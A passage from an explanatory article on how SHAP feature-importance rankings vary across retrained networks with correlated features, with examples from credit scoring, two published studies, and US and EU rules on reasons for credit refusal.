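The report would also give the correlation between total income and salary, which is 0.95. If neither is related to the other features, this gives each a variance inflation factor of 10.3. Adding their signed SHAP values in each row gives the pair a joint importance of 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Together they therefore matter more than missed payments, a fact that a reader could overlook in the five separate scores.

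An acceptable summary would be: "Across 20 networks trained on this table with different seeds, missed payments was the most important single feature on average. Total income and salary came next, but their order is unresolved."

The sentence "Total income is the second most important driver of default, ahead of salary" overclaims. It gives an order that the results from the 20 networks don't support. The word "driver" also suggests that changing an applicant's income would change the risk of default, which no importance score can show. Finally, the sentence leaves out that the result comes from one table.

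If the gaps and noise stayed the same, about 30 networks would be enough to establish the order of account age and recent applications with Holm's correction. Establishing the order of total income and salary would take about 160. The lender may reasonably decide that ranking these two isn't worth 140 more training runs.

### Two published rankings

Some applied studies already report part of this, though mostly for other kinds of model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive association between control measures and chikungunya fever incidence*, studied an outbreak of this mosquito-borne disease in 143 villages and communities in Foshan, China. They trained a random forest on eight features 100 times, changing only the seed, and reported each feature's mean rank and how often it ranked in the top three.

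The share of patients isolated in hospital ranked first in every run, and the density of construction sites was in the top three in 96%. Rooftop density was in the top three in 45% of runs and green space in 41%. The density of outdoor mosquito lamps was never in the top three. These frequencies show how close rooftop density and green space were, whereas a single list would only have put one of them third.

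Chen and colleagues report an importance of 18.60 for the isolation rate, with a "95% CI" of 16.31 to 20.51. By their description of the method, this interval is the middle 95% of the scores over runs, so it describes how much the score varies from one forest to another. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a confidence interval for the average would be about 18.4 to 18.8. Both intervals are useful, but readers need to know which one is reported.

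Neither interval includes the uncertainty from which villages were in the data. In a random forest, each tree uses its own random sample of the rows, and adding trees averages this randomness away. With enough trees, 100 seeds would give almost identical rankings, even if data from another 143 villages would have given a very different ranking. The forest also explained only about 21% of the variance in log-transformed incidence.

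The isolation rate ranked first in all 100 runs, but this doesn't show that a higher isolation rate lowers incidence. Chen and colleagues point out that the severity of an outbreak can affect how many patients are isolated. They therefore repeated the analysis without this feature, and construction sites ranked first.

They also checked for multicollinearity and considered it absent if every variance inflation factor was below 5 and every pair of features had a Spearman correlation below 0.70. The correlation limit matters because, with only two features, the variance inflation factor stays below 5 until their correlation reaches 0.89.

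Xiong, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, varied the data instead. They predicted which of 487 patients would be injured again after knee-ligament surgery, as 64 were. They drew 500 samples of the patients with replacement, refitted a random forest and a logistic regression to each, and recorded how often each of 30 features ranked in the top three.

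| Feature | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of movement | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Depressive symptoms | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| Third feature | 71.6% (hamstring strength) | 68.4% (loading rate when walking) |

Every random procedure used the same seed, so the frequencies reflect variation from sampling patients. This was sensible for logistic regression, which has a single best solution. Repeating the analysis with 500 seeds on the same patients would have put the same three features in the top three every time and shown none of this uncertainty.

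The two models rank fear of movement and depressive symptoms in opposite order. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the top features were moderately stable but lower ranks varied considerably. They call the rankings exploratory because there were only about two injuries per feature.

For an MLP, varying only the seed leaves out the uncertainty that Xiong and colleagues measured, and resampling the patients with one seed leaves out the effect of the starting weights. If the budget allows only one set of runs, using a new seed and a new sample of rows in each run would cover both sources of variation, but it couldn't show how much each contributes.

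### Wording for unstable pairs

Caraker and colleagues propose a standard disclosure for correlated features. It lists the features in the group, the correlation threshold, and the estimated flip rate, with a statement that the features' relative ranking is unstable across seeds. It also includes advice to treat the features as "interchangeable contributors" and a statement that the ranking between groups is stable because $Z$ exceeds 1.96. A second version gives the group's total importance and its share of the whole, with a note that readers may select any one of its features.

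Naming the group and giving a flip rate are good practice, but two of the claims need more evidence than the template requires. A $Z$ above 1.96 doesn't show that a ranking is stable from one network to the next. An unstable order also doesn't show that features are interchangeable, because one of them may carry information that the others lack. To test whether the features are interchangeable, the analyst can leave out each one in turn, retrain, and compare the errors.

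A more careful version of the invented example would read, "Total income and salary have a correlation of 0.95. Of the 20 networks, 12 ranked total income higher and 8 ranked salary higher, so 51% of network pairs disagreed. We therefore report the two features as tied." This gives readers the counts and makes no claim about what would happen if the lender dropped one of the features.

### Reasons for refusing credit

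A lender that refuses an application in the United States must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from America's Credit Unions explains that the reasons the lender states must be specific and include the principal ones. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, writes in its official interpretation of the rule that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB adds in an appendix with sample forms that a lender does not meet the notice requirement if it lists reasons other than the factors it used.

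If a network made the decision, the factors "actually considered or scored" are most naturally the ones that network used, although none of these passages mentions SHAP or retraining. An average over other networks may therefore not answer the legal question, even if it is stable. A global ranking of the deployed network isn't enough either, because the reasons for one applicant's decision can differ from the network's overall ranking.

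Error in explaining the deployed network matters most for such a letter. If two SHAP runs on the same network give an applicant different top reasons, at least one run has the order wrong, and the lender should draw more samples. The lender can use Goldwasser and Hooker's method to tell when the leading reasons are settled.

The explanation also depends on the background rows, because SHAP compares the applicant with them. The main reasons it gives for a decision may differ depending on whether those rows are all other applicants or only approved ones. The lender should therefore save the network, the applicant's data, the background rows and the SHAP settings for each decision, so that it can reproduce the explanation later.

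If a lender retrains its network between March and June, an applicant who is refused in both months on the same data may get different reasons each time. Both sets of reasons can be accurate, because different networks made the two decisions. Lin and Wang write that regulators require "clear and consistent reasons", but the passages quoted here call for specific and accurate reasons, and consistency across retraining is their addition.

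Disagreement between models' reasons is still worth measuring, because applicants may act on the first letter they receive. In the simulated lending test of Caraker and colleagues, the top two reasons differed between at least two of the 25 XGBoost models for 72% of refused applicants. A lender could report how often two of its own networks give the same applicant different reasons. That rate wouldn't rise automatically with the number of models, as the 72% figure would.

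Recent changes to US rules do not appear to affect lenders' duty to give accurate reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the regulator told lenders in a 2022 circular that they must give specific reasons even if they use "black-box" models. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal removed an explanation of how the rule applies to algorithms, but not the rule itself or the official interpretation.

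The regulator then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment removes liability for disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a neutral policy), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programs. NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the amendment, describes changes in the same areas in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Neither summary lists a change to the rules on reasons for refusal.

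### Model-risk guidance and the EU AI Act

Caraker and colleagues also connect unstable rankings with SR 11-7, US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk. They recommend that banks report income and debt-to-income ratio as interchangeable risk drivers when their order is unstable. This recommendation is their own, since the guidance is six years older than SHAP and can't contain a rule about SHAP rankings. A bank that relies on the guidance should check whether supervisors have revised or replaced it.

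Article 13 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also document any known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger people's health, safety or basic rights.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

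Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are a known circumstance of this kind, and that providers who rely on a single model's SHAP ranking do not comply with Article 13 if features are correlated. They note that this is their own interpretation, not legal advice, and that no authority has reviewed it.

The second claim goes further than the quoted text. Article 13 concerns whether deployers can interpret the output of the system they use. An accurate ranking for that system's network may help them do so, even if retraining would change the ranking. The case for disclosure is stronger if a provider presents the ranking as a lasting fact about borrowers, or retrains the network and leaves the old ranking in the documentation.
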